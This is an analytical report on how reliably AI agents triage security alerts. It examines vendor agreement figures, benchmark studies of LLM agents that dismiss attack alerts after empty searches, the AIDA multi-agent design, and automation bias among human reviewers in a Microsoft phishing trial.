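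### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

In the summer of 2026, the security company Stellar Cyber announced that its automatic triage had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time in 124 days of customer trials. The company calls the study independent, but it is unclear who compared the verdicts. Help Net Security's reprint of the announcement, *Stellar Cyber’s Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, attributes the figures to end-of-trial reports that customers submitted, while Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* says that customers received the reports.

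The counts are also inconsistent. Stellar Cyber states that it analysed 138,475 alerts and closed 64% of them, which would be about 88,600. Help Net Security reports only 8,047 closures and gives the 64% as a share of the verdicts that the software issued, which implies about 12,600 verdicts. The 1,875 escalated alerts are 15% of that total, which matches the share Stellar Cyber gives for escalations. On these numbers, only about one in 11 of the evaluated alerts received a verdict. The software may have merged many of the remaining alerts, nearly 126,000, into larger cases, but neither account explains what happened to them.

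If the 99.7% applies to the 12,600 verdicts, the software and the analysts disagreed about 38 times. At worst, the software dismissed 38 alerts that the analysts considered real, or about 2% of roughly 1,900 real threats. That would be a good result if the analysts were right, but it might apply only to phishing, since Stellar Cyber says it trained the models on phishing patterns. The company keeps a human review step, and its marketing manager, Lisa Liu, told Help Net Security that one missed call "could compound into a disastrous incident".

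### Agreement with analysts

Analysts can make the same mistakes as the software. Suppose ten of 1,000 alerts come from attacks and the analysts recognise six of them. Software that escalates the same six and closes the rest agrees with the analysts every time, so its recall appears perfect even though it missed four of the ten attack alerts. If a better version also escalates one of those four, agreement falls to 99.9%, and the additional attack alert it caught counts as a false alarm.

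Software that has learned from analysts' past decisions is likely to make the same mistakes they do. The 1.36% false-negative rate of AACT, the Sophos classifier, is also based on analysts' verdicts, so it leaves out any attack they missed.

Agreement is even weaker evidence if analysts see the software's verdict before they decide. Elastic measures the "correctness" of AI verdicts in its own SOC by comparing each verdict with the analyst's reason for closing the case, and reports that it rose from 60% to 92%. When analysts choose that reason, they have a summary with the AI verdict at the top. The software also reads analysts' reasons for closing earlier cases under the same rule, and is instructed to treat them as the truth. The increase could come from better verdicts, closer imitation of the analysts, or analysts who follow the software. Elastic has since added a button that closes a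 case and marks the AI as correct, which makes agreement the quickest choice.

Elastic suggests that customers considering automatic closure first compare the AI's verdicts with how their analysts would handle the same alerts. This is a sensible way to find obvious errors, especially if the analysts decide without seeing the AI's verdicts, but it can't reveal an attack that both would dismiss.

Very high agreement can be a reason for caution. Engineers with three to eight years of experience labelled the SIR-Bench cases and agreed with each other on 94.2% of triage decisions. Those cases were probably harder than ordinary phishing reports. Even so, 99.7% agreement suggests that most of Stellar Cyber's alerts were easy or that the two sets of verdicts weren't independent.

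The table compares the published figures. None of the vendors' figures for their commercial products comes with a count of missed attacks.

| Source | Figure and what it is a share of | Who measured it | How they identified attacks | Attacks tested | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begimher and colleagues | 97.1% of attacks | The agent's developer | Staged attacks | 475 | 2.9% |
| Eilertsen and colleagues | 93% of runs on attack logs | The system's designers | Staged attack | 1, in 400 runs | 0–4% |
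| Lazer and colleagues | 100% of attack alerts | The system's designers | Invented alerts | 4 | 0% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* | 98% of all alerts (GPT-5) | The benchmark's designers | Labelled datasets | 50 | 4% |
| *I2C-GRPO* | 76% of attack alerts (GPT-5-mini) | Designers of another method | Labelled dataset | 400 | 24% |
| Rapid7 | 99.93% of an unclear total | The vendor | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
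| Stellar Cyber | 99.7% of an unclear total | Unclear | Analysts' verdicts | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elastic | 92% of verdicts compared | The vendor, in its own SOC | Analysts' verdicts | Not stated | Not stated |

### Missed alerts and missed intrusions

One intrusion can raise many alerts, and a SOC may still stop it if a single alert reaches an analyst in time. How much the extra alerts help depends on whether triage errors are independent from one alert to the next.

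Suppose an intrusion raises ten alerts and triage has a 40% chance of dismissing each one, which is close to the lowest miss rate (40.4%) among five language-model approaches tested in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. If the errors are independent, triage dismisses all ten alerts in about one in 10,000 such intrusions (0.4¹⁰). If the errors are fully correlated, it dismisses all ten, and so misses the intrusion, 40% of the time.

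Most systems probably fall in between. In a simple model, a share s of intrusions get one verdict that covers all ten alerts, and the rest get ten independent verdicts. The chance of losing every alert is then 0.4s + 0.4¹⁰(1 − s).

| Intrusions with one shared verdict (s) | Chance of losing all ten alerts |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 100% | 40% |

Suppression rules and labels that cover a whole cluster of alerts give many alerts the same verdict. If the alerts share a verdict in one intrusion out of ten, a complete miss becomes nearly 400 times as likely.

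*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports both missed alerts and missed attacks in a simulation of a large technology company. Software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model decided which to close. Gemini 3.1 flash-lite closed 31 of 59 attack alerts (53%) and left 17 of 39 detected attacks (44%) with no open alert. Gemini 4 closed 21 of the alerts (36%) and left 12 of the attacks (31%) with none. There were only about 1.5 attack alerts per detected attack, so for many attacks, closing one alert was enough to miss the attack.

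A fuller version of the system raised alerts on several of the people, devices and services linked to an attack, and sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts. Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every attack it judged still had at least one other alert left. However, only 25 attacks depended on the model's verdicts, so the result is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 11%. In three new simulations, the model missed four attacks entirely.

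Even when triage missed none of the attacks that raised alerts, the system as a whole missed many. In the first simulations of the fuller version, 82 of 209 attacks (39%) never raised an alert.

### Figures a buyer should ask for

A buyer should ask for test results at the settings it intends to use, including:

- The number of attack alerts in the test and the number that triage dismissed. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, a vendor needs about 300 independent attack alerts without a miss.
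- The number of separate intrusions, how many lost every alert, and how long the others took to reach a person.
- The investigation load, with a count of where every alert went, including any that the software merged, marked as informational or left without a verdict.
- The share of attacks among the test alerts, without which a buyer can't interpret accuracy or negative predictive value.
- How the testers decided which alerts were attacks, and whether analysts saw the software's verdicts first.
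- The results of trivial policies on the same alerts. In *I2C-GRPO*, flagging everything catches all 400 malicious alerts, but only 28.6% of the flagged alerts are malicious. In *CT0*, simple counting beat the model.
- Results on types of attack that the developers didn't use for tuning. The full system that Canale tested caught 88% of attacks of the types used to tune its rules and 17% of the others.
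- A miss rate for the buyer's own alerts, based on human review of a random sample of closed ones.

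## Why do AI agents close alerts that belong to real attacks?

An AI agent that triages alerts has to find much of its own evidence. When its searches return nothing, it often closes the alert as harmless, even though the searches may have been too narrow. Having the agent review its own verdict can make the results worse, and agents seldom search more thoroughly before closing an alert than before escalating one. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues documented these patterns in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, then built AIDA, a system that missed far fewer attack alerts. Their test was narrow, though, and a simple rule written with hindsight would have beaten AIDA on it.

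### ALERT-BENCH

The benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* supplies a file of the relevant network traffic with each alert. In Tsegai and colleagues' ALERT-BENCH, the agent receives only the alert and has to decide what to search for.

The researchers replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company network through Wazuh, an open-source SIEM. A staged attacker scanned a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program that runs websites, then scanned other services and gained administrator rights on a machine. Of the 1,247 alerts in the sample, 225 came from the attack and 1,022 were harmless. Most of the harmless alerts were for successful mail logins, ordinary encrypted connections or generic detection events. An agent had to escalate or dismiss each alert. Before deciding, it could search alerts and events by machine, user, address or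 time, count them, and look for unusual patterns.

Tsegai and colleagues compared five common ways of organising such an agent. All five used the same search tools and GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The counts in the table follow from the published rates and F1 scores.

| Method | How it works | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 (40.4%) | 1 |
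| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen in light of earlier results | 116 (51.6%) | 15 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 (54.2%) | 3 |
| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of the verdict | 115 (51.1%) | 65 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then a set of checking questions and a revision | 158 (70.2%) | 69 |

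Direct-Prompt had the best F1 score, 0.744, with a recall of 0.596. That recall means it caught 134 attack alerts and missed 91. F1 is twice the number of attacks caught, divided by the same number plus the misses and false alarms:

268 / (268 + 91 + false alarms) = 0.744.

This gives about one false alarm. Direct-Prompt therefore correctly classified 134 attack alerts and 1,021 harmless ones, or 92.6% of all alerts. A vendor could truthfully advertise it as 93% accurate, although it dismissed two in five attack alerts.

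More computation did not improve the results. Direct-Prompt used the fewest tokens, at 5,075 per alert, while Chain-of-Verification used 33,438 and had the lowest F1 score.

The methods often missed different alerts, and only 26 of the 225 attack alerts were missed by all five. A SOC that escalated an alert whenever any of the methods did would have caught the other 199, or 88%, but would also have escalated 143 harmless alerts. Three attack alerts were harder to identify because they came from log lines that also appear in harmless activity, identical except for the time and process number.

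### Empty searches

Agents were much more likely to dismiss an attack alert when their searches returned no records. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. Further searches often made the problem worse because they produced more empty results. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when every search found something, but only 11.9% after two empty searches.

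An empty search result shows only that nothing matched that search. The agent may have chosen the wrong time window or searched for a detail that appears only once. Across the five methods, agents that had found no records dismissed 937 harmless alerts and 211 attack alerts. Attacks made up 18.4% of these dismissals, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample, so closing an alert after finding nothing was no safer than closing one at random.

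This evidence is correlational, because Tsegai and colleagues did not control which searches came back empty, and alerts with few related records may be harder to judge for other reasons. Empty searches also can't explain every miss, because the agent had found at least one record in 391 of the 602 wrong dismissals.

Tests outside security point to the same weakness. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied how 12 language models use commercial data services. On one service, a search for people with the job level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 results. The same search with "vice_president" returned no results and no error message, because the service doesn't recognise that term. An agent can't tell from such a result whether nothing matches or the service didn't recognise a search term.

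In 41% of the 94 test runs that ended with no results, the models told the user that what they had looked for did not exist. They tried a different value in only 11 of the 94 runs, and none of those attempts succeeded. Most answers hedged somewhat, but a triage agent that must either close or escalate an alert cannot hedge. The researchers are affiliated with Monid, the company whose platform they used to reach the services, though their findings are not particularly favorable to its suppliers.

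The remedy was simple in this case. In all 88 attempts to fill in one search field, the models used a term that the service didn't recognise. When the researchers put the accepted terms into the tool's machine-readable description, the models made this mistake in none of 89 attempts. Li and colleagues also suggest that when a search returns nothing, the agent should repeat it without the filter. In a SOC, an agent could use this to check whether the SIEM holds any records for the machine at all. If it holds none, the logs may be missing, which is a reason to escalate.

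### Why a second look can do harm

Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification both have an agent review its first verdict, and both introduced more errors than they corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 verdicts and made 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. In 74 of the 95 changes under Self-Refine, the agent had retrieved no new records, so it was mostly reinterpreting what it already had.

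Self-Refine mainly added false alarms, which rose from 8 to 65. Chain-of-Verification did more harm to security because its review reduced the number of attack alerts it caught from 121 to 67.

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives a formula that helps explain these results:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × repair rate) − (share right at first × damage rate).

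The published scores imply that Chain-of-Verification judged 1,127 alerts correctly and 120 incorrectly before its review. The review corrected 21% of the wrong verdicts but made 12% of the right ones wrong. Because right verdicts outnumbered wrong ones by more than nine to one, the review introduced about five times as many errors as it fixed. Self-Refine shows the same pattern, correcting 14% of wrong verdicts and making 7% of right ones wrong.

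A missed attack does far more harm than a needless review, so many extra false alarms could be acceptable if the second look caught more attacks. But Chain-of-Verification lost 54 attack alerts overall, and Self-Refine lost about six, judging from the scores.

Self-review can work well on other tasks, but it is poorly suited to triage because most first verdicts are already right. Zhang tested 29 open models and found that self-review lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 on yes/no reading questions, but for only 10 of 28 on maths problems. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on the maths problems, where most of its first answers had been wrong. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) also found that self-correction generally improved results on its benchmarks.

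### Too little work before dismissal

An analyst will check an escalated alert, but a closed one may never be looked at again, so an agent should need more evidence to close an alert than to escalate one. The cost comparison for automated triage also implies this. None of the five methods required it. For each method, the average number of searches before closing an alert was within 25% of the average before escalating one.

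Most of the agents also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification averaged 1.68 before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation, and ReAct averaged 0.92 and 1.24. Self-Consistency and Self-Refine showed the same pattern, and only Direct-Prompt showed no difference. This partly overlaps with the finding on empty searches, since an agent that finds nothing usually dismisses the alert. But it also means that these designs let an agent close an alert after few successful searches.

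### AIDA

Tsegai and colleagues designed AIDA to address these weaknesses. It divides the work among three language-model agents and one ordinary program, which share a record called the Investigation Ledger. AIDA can add entries to the ledger but never overwrites them.

1. The Strategist, a language-model agent, decides what to search for. The Executor, which uses no language model, runs each search and records in the ledger whether it found something, found nothing or failed.
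2. After at most five searches, the Strategist has to commit to a verdict and cite the evidence for it.
3. The Adversary receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's private reasoning. It looks for evidence that contradicts the verdict and for important gaps.
4. The Judge compares the verdict and the challenge with the evidence. It then makes the final decision or asks for another round of searches, up to a total of three rounds.

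The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

In one case, a user's mail account had seven successful logins from the same internal address within three minutes. The Strategist judged, with a confidence of 0.95, that an attacker was using a script to access the account. The Adversary pointed out that no logins had failed or come from outside, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The Judge correctly closed the alert. But an intruder who controlled that computer and knew the password might have left similar records, so even a well-supported dismissal can be wrong if the logs don't record enough to tell the two apart.

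On the same 1,247 alerts, again with GPT-4.1, AIDA missed seven of the attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 12 harmless ones. It caught 23 of the 26 attack alerts that all five earlier methods had missed. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to people, while a perfect system would have sent only the 18.0% that came from the attack. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents on average. At that price, processing NCSA's 13,764 remaining daily alerts would cost about $1,500 a day.

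AIDA also searched more before dismissing an alert (4.79 searches on average) than before escalating one (2.27). A search returned no results in only ten of the 225 attack investigations. These were still the difficult cases, since AIDA missed four of the ten but only three of the other 215.

### Which parts of AIDA helped

The Judge overturned the Strategist's verdict 31 times, and every change removed a false alarm. It never reversed the Strategist's dismissal of an attack alert, and it never requested a second round. The Strategist had therefore already dismissed all seven attack alerts that AIDA missed. Without the Judge's corrections, AIDA would have escalated 43 harmless alerts instead of 12 but caught the same attacks.

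The low miss rate must then come from an earlier stage, and the Strategist's instructions may explain much of it. The researchers told it to treat dismissing an alert as the riskier decision and to try other searches when the first ones returned little. They also told it that an alert without related events is not necessarily harmless, and that in scanning attacks the alert itself may contain the only sign of the attack.

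Tsegai and colleagues tested AIDA with parts removed on 300 of the alerts, 54 of which came from the attack. They also ran the full system with five open models, which anyone can download. The table converts their published rates into counts.

| Set-up | Model | Attack alerts missed (of 54) | Harmless alerts escalated (of 246) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 5 |
| Strategist and Adversary | GPT-4.1 | 3 | 9 |
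| Strategist and Judge | GPT-4.1 | 2 | 4 |
| Full AIDA | GPT-4.1 | 4 | 1 |
| Full AIDA | Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 |
| Full AIDA | Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 |
| Full AIDA | Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 |
| Full AIDA | GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 |
| Full AIDA | Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attack alerts as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. All these set-ups kept the Executor and the ledger, so the tests can't separate the effects of those two components from those of the Strategist's instructions. Letting the Adversary make the final decision instead of the Judge clearly made F1 worse, mostly because of false alarms. The benefit of adding the Adversary was not statistically significant. The version without it missed two fewer attack alerts, a difference that could easily be chance, and cost less than half as much.

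Other evidence for a separate reviewer is mixed. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session had an F1 score of 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for a repeated review in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, not significantly different from the fresh-session score.

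Qwen3.5 9B made as many errors of each kind as GPT-4.1 and is small enough for organisations to run on their own hardware, which is encouraging for those that don't want to send their logs to an outside company. But AIDA's structure does not guarantee good triage. Among the other open models, Gemma4 31B caught every attack alert but raised 31 false alarms, and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts. A SOC that changes the model behind its triage system should therefore repeat its tests, even if nothing else changes.

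### A benchmark made mostly of web scans

Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH and none of the harmless ones. A system that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed all others would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms. AIDA missed seven attack alerts and raised 12 false alarms.

Nobody could have chosen that policy without seeing the labels, and it would work badly on a website where the same errors occur all the time. But its success shows that the benchmark mainly tests whether an agent can recognise web scanning. Only five attack alerts came from other activity, and AIDA missed four of them, including one of the two for an attacker gaining administrator rights. Five alerts are too few for a reliable miss rate, and the 3.1% figure is almost no guide to how AIDA handles these later, more dangerous steps.

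All 225 attack alerts also came from one attack. Even Chain-of-Verification, the worst method, escalated 67 of them, and an analyst might well have discovered the attack from those. The miss rates therefore don't measure the share of intrusions a SOC would overlook.

A real alert queue would probably contain far more failed attacks than this test, since they caused more than a quarter of the alerts at NCSA. If AIDA escalated failed scans as readily as it did the scans in this test, it could send NCSA's nine-person team thousands of alerts a day. A SOC would have to merge such alerts or decide which scans deserve attention, and ALERT-BENCH doesn't test either task.

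### Results beyond the first test

Tsegai and colleagues based AIDA's design on failures they had found in the same 1,247 alerts they later used to score it. They also adjusted its instructions using another 170 alerts from the same attack. They rightly left those 170 out of the scores, but the instructions may still suit this attack unusually well.

A second staged attack is a better test. It included password cracking, remote commands and data theft, and the researchers used the same instructions as before. Of the 337 alerts, 20 belonged to the attack. AIDA missed one of these and escalated two harmless alerts. This is a good result, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true miss rate could be as high as about 25%.

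In the one case where the agents missed an attack, the Strategist searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long scan. The search returned only the original alert, and all three language-model agents agreed to dismiss it. The Adversary and the Judge can't run searches, so they are likely to miss an attack if the Strategist looks in the wrong place and neither of them notices.

Both attacks come from the same family of simulated networks, and independent data are hard to find. Uetz and colleagues looked for existing alert datasets for their own study and found only one that met their requirements, which also comes from this family.

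Newer models may need less help than GPT-4.1. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed very few attack alerts, but each alert came with the relevant evidence. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested agents that had to find the evidence themselves, using logs and questions from a public security contest. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points with 603 tool calls. DeepSeek v4 Flash made 4,938 calls and earned 73.9%, so again more searching did not lead to a better result.

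The contest questions all concern real attacks, so they don't test whether an agent can correctly dismiss alerts. The contest data have also been public since 2017, and some models could answer many of the questions without looking at the logs. In Canale's simulation, where models had to choose between closing and keeping alerts, the newer Gemini 4 still closed 36% of the attack alerts. A better model will probably close fewer attack alerts, but a SOC can't assume it will close none.

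Text written by an intruder may also sway a language model's verdict. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that AIDA can err when an attacker has influenced the evidence, and recommend human review of high-impact decisions.

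## Do human reviewers catch a wrong downgrade?

Human reviewers catch some wrong downgrades, but they miss more when they can see the software's verdict. In a Microsoft trial, analysts who saw an AI agent wrongly call a phishing email "not malicious" missed the attack 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict. When the agent wrongly called an email "malicious", analysts made the same mistake only slightly more often than those without AI. Reviewers never see many wrong downgrades, because software closes the alerts first.

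### Microsoft's phishing trial

Employees who receive a suspicious email can often report it to their SOC, where an analyst checks it. Microsoft sells an AI agent that triages these reports. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, describes a trial of the agent with 167 outside security analysts. Each analyst sorted 25 emails into malicious and not malicious, using screenshots, the message text, lists of links and safe copies of attachments. Bono, who works at Microsoft, assigned the analysts at random to three groups:

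- The control group (52 analysts) saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
- The "Aware" group (56) saw the agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. The emails that the agent had flagged as malicious came first.
- The "Blind" group (59) saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group, but with no verdicts and no mention of AI.

The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono introduced errors. For ten malicious emails, Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and added a generic explanation that fitted the email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the explanation for a real one. Bono also changed the verdict on five harmless emails to "malicious".

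Each analyst's queue contained one false positive and one false negative, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails with correct verdicts. The agent therefore appeared to catch four out of five attacks, a recall of 80%. Bono says this is close to what Microsoft measures on large samples.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts' decision | Aware group | Control group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Malicious", correct | Malicious | 88% | 82% | 0.367 |
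| "Malicious", false | Malicious | 54% | 48% | 0.568 |
| "Not malicious", correct | Not malicious | 86% | 65% | 0.009 |
| "Not malicious", false | Not malicious | 46% | 17% | 0.001 |

The control group judged the same kinds of email without seeing the verdicts. Its results show that the false "malicious" verdicts had little measurable effect, since about half of the analysts found those emails suspicious anyway. The Aware group also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each compared with 1.9. (The published table gives these times in seconds, but they add up to about 50 for a queue of 25 emails, so they must be minutes.)

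Bono concludes that the analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts. This is probably right, but the test was small. The 95% interval for the effect of a false "malicious" verdict runs from about 13 percentage points less agreement to 25 points more.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it, which is the risk when a system wrongly downgrades an alert.

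Some of the Aware group's trust was reasonable, though. Bono had told these analysts that 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct, which was true of their queues. An analyst who knows this should want stronger evidence before calling an email with that verdict an attack. The verdicts also helped with harmless emails. The control group wrongly called 35% of them malicious, compared with 14% for the Aware group.

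The pay scheme also rewarded this trust. Pay depended on speed and on a score that gave four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On the 20 emails the agent called "not malicious", the published rates imply an average of 18.5 points for the Aware group and 15.7 for the control group. The control group would have scored higher only if a missed attack lost more than about 14 times as many points as a false alarm. In a SOC, a missed attack usually does far more than 14 times as much damage as a false alarm, so behaviour that raised scores in the trial could be harmful at work.

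Experience only partly protects reviewers from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

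People don't always defer more to software than to colleagues. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI system or a human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI found as many cancers as the human readers and raised more false alarms, so the advantage may come mostly from readers rejecting false alarms. Microsoft's analysts rejected false alarms about as well with AI as without it.

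The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions if a correction took extra work or if they liked AI. Reviewers would probably also correct fewer wrong downgrades on a triage screen that closes an alert with one click but requires a written reason to reopen it.

### Resolve-benign

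Customers' analysts normally don't see the agent's "not malicious" verdicts. Under a practice that Bono calls "resolve-benign", the agent closes every email it considers harmless, and people review only the ones it flags. Microsoft also says that the agent resolves false alarms and leaves malicious cases open for an analyst. According to Microsoft, more than 90% of reported emails are false alarms in most organisations, so this practice removes most of the analysts' queue.

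Microsoft's *Security Alert Triage Agent* page describes an agent that triages several types of alert and can learn from analysts' feedback on some of them. Under resolve-benign, where the agent automatically closes alerts it judges benign, it would get little feedback on attacks it wrongly closed, as with other automatic closure.

Bono calculated what would have happened if analysts in the Aware group, who reviewed all 25 emails, had seen only the flagged ones. No separate group worked this way. The main measure was the number of malicious emails that analysts correctly identified per minute.

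| Scenario | Gain over control group | Share of gain from resolve-benign |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect agent, 11.8% of emails malicious | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 80% precision and recall, 11.8% malicious | 5.0 times | 78% |
| Perfect agent, 20% malicious | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 80% precision and recall, 20% malicious | 3.1 times | 83% |

The rest of the gain came from seeing the verdicts and explanations. Microsoft advertises the 6.5-fold figure, which assumes a perfect agent. The 5.0-fold figure fits Microsoft's own measurements better.

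Most of the gain comes from having fewer non-malicious emails to read. If 11.8% of reports are malicious, an analyst without the agent has to read between eight and nine emails on average for each malicious one, while an analyst who sees only the emails flagged by a perfect agent reads one.

The measure also leaves out attacks that the agent closes. Its formula for resolve-benign is

agent's precision × share of flagged attacks that analysts confirm ÷ average minutes per flagged email.

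The formula measures how efficiently analysts use their time, but it leaves out recall, the share of attacks that the agent flags. An agent that wrongly dismissed half of all attacks would score as well as one that dismissed none, as long as its flags were equally accurate and the flagged emails took as long to review.

### Is it worth reviewing what the agent cleared?

Bono concludes that showing analysts the emails the agent considers harmless has little benefit, because analysts usually agree with the agent and the review takes time. On this reading, the 46% miss rate supports resolve-benign.

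But the same result means analysts caught 54% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared. Resolve-benign would have caught none of them. The control group caught 83%, which suggests a third option of having people review these emails without seeing the agent's verdict.

The table applies the trial's rates to 100 malicious emails and an agent with 80% recall. It assumes that analysts confirm 88% of the attacks the agent flags, and that reviewers who can't see the agent's verdict do as well as the control group. The two columns of extra minutes use the average times for harmless emails, about 1.8 minutes in the Aware group and 2.4 in the control group.

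| Handling of "not malicious" emails | Attacks caught out of 100 | Extra minutes per 20 cleared emails | False alarms per 20 cleared emails | Extra minutes per extra attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close without review | 70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Review with the verdict shown | 81 | 36 | 2.7 | 67 |
| Review with the verdict hidden | 87 | 48 | 6.7 | 58 |

Reviewers would catch about 11 more attacks out of 100 if they saw the verdict, and about 17 more if it were hidden. At $75 an hour, the wage in the earlier cost example, finding each extra attack would cost less than $100 in reading time. Reviewers take longer per email when the verdict is hidden, but they find more attacks, so the reading time per attack is slightly lower. The main drawback of hiding the verdict is the number of false alarms, which take further work to resolve.

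These costs depend on how often the agent is wrong. In the trial, one in 20 emails it cleared was malicious. If the rate were one in 1,000, hidden-verdict review would take about 48 hours of reading per extra attack caught, or roughly $3,600. Bono's advice would then be reasonable for most reported emails, though perhaps not for those sent to people who can approve payments. A SOC can't tell how often its own agent is wrong unless someone reviews at least a sample of what the agent closes.

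### Limits of the trial

The finding about wrong "not malicious" verdicts comes from one decision per analyst. About 26 of 56 analysts in the Aware group missed the attack, compared with about nine of 52 in the control group. Treating the decisions as independent puts the difference at roughly 12 to 46 percentage points (95% interval). The real uncertainty is larger because the analysts shared the same ten emails. The direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain.

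The email order also differed between the groups. The wrongly cleared attack always came after the five flagged emails in the Aware group, but could appear anywhere in the control group. Some reviewers in the Aware group may have missed it because they were tired or thought they had already seen all the dangerous emails. The Blind group saw the emails in the same order as the Aware group but without the verdicts, so its miss rate would help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts. Bono uses the Blind group to analyse productivity but reports accuracy only for the other two.

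It is also unclear how well the results apply to real errors. The agent had recognised all ten attacks before Bono changed the verdicts. Attacks that the agent really misses are probably harder for people to spot too, in which case the 54% and 83% catch rates are too high for real errors. Real explanations could also be more persuasive than the generic ones in the trial, because the agent would write them about the specific email.

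Bono's conclusion that resolve-benign doesn't reduce protection has weaker support than the finding about wrong verdicts. Average recall was 0.79 in the control group. Under resolve-benign, it would rise to 0.88 with a perfect agent but fall to 0.70 with an agent at 80% recall. After adjustment for the analysts' experience, the estimated fall was 0.04 (p = 0.497).

That fall is not statistically significant, but a real loss is still possible. The p-value implies a 95% interval from a loss of about 15 percentage points to a gain of about 8. The trial was too small to answer one of its main questions, which was whether recall would stay within a narrow band, such as 3 points either way.

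The adjustment for experience also needs more explanation. Analysts with less than a year of experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than more experienced analysts, perhaps because juniors handle more reported emails in their daily work. They made up 20% of the Aware group and 31% of the control group. That imbalance would account for only about one point of the difference in recall between the groups, yet the adjustment reduced the difference by five points.

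Microsoft has an interest in results that support its product, but it published the unfavourable 46% figure too. An independent trial with more attacks, including some the agent had actually missed, would be much more convincing.

### Hiding the verdict

No trial has yet compared how human reviewers handle security alerts that software wrongly closed when they can see the software's verdict and when they can't. Medical studies give some idea of what to expect.

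In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of finding in 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output immediately, and others had to record a provisional diagnosis first. The second group took no longer overall and rarely changed their minds after seeing the output. Recording a diagnosis first made them less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

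This is less of a problem in triage, where a SOC can escalate an alert if either the reviewer or the software classifies it as malicious. An alert the software flags is then escalated even if the reviewer still thinks it is benign.

People sometimes abandon a correct answer even after recording it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%, and then saw AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they dropped a correct judgment for a wrong suggestion. In another 29, they corrected a mistake after seeing the advice. The 7% is not comparable with Microsoft's 46%, because the AI gave good advice in many of the 560 assessments. But it is a reason to keep the first answer on file rather than overwrite it.

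Reviewers may also draw conclusions from a missing verdict. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested 259 clinicians on patients who were short of breath and could have up to three conditions. In one group, the AI hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message that it deferred to the clinician. On these difficult decisions, clinicians failed to treat a condition that needed treatment 31% of the time without AI, 41% when they saw the wrong prediction and 42% when the AI deferred.

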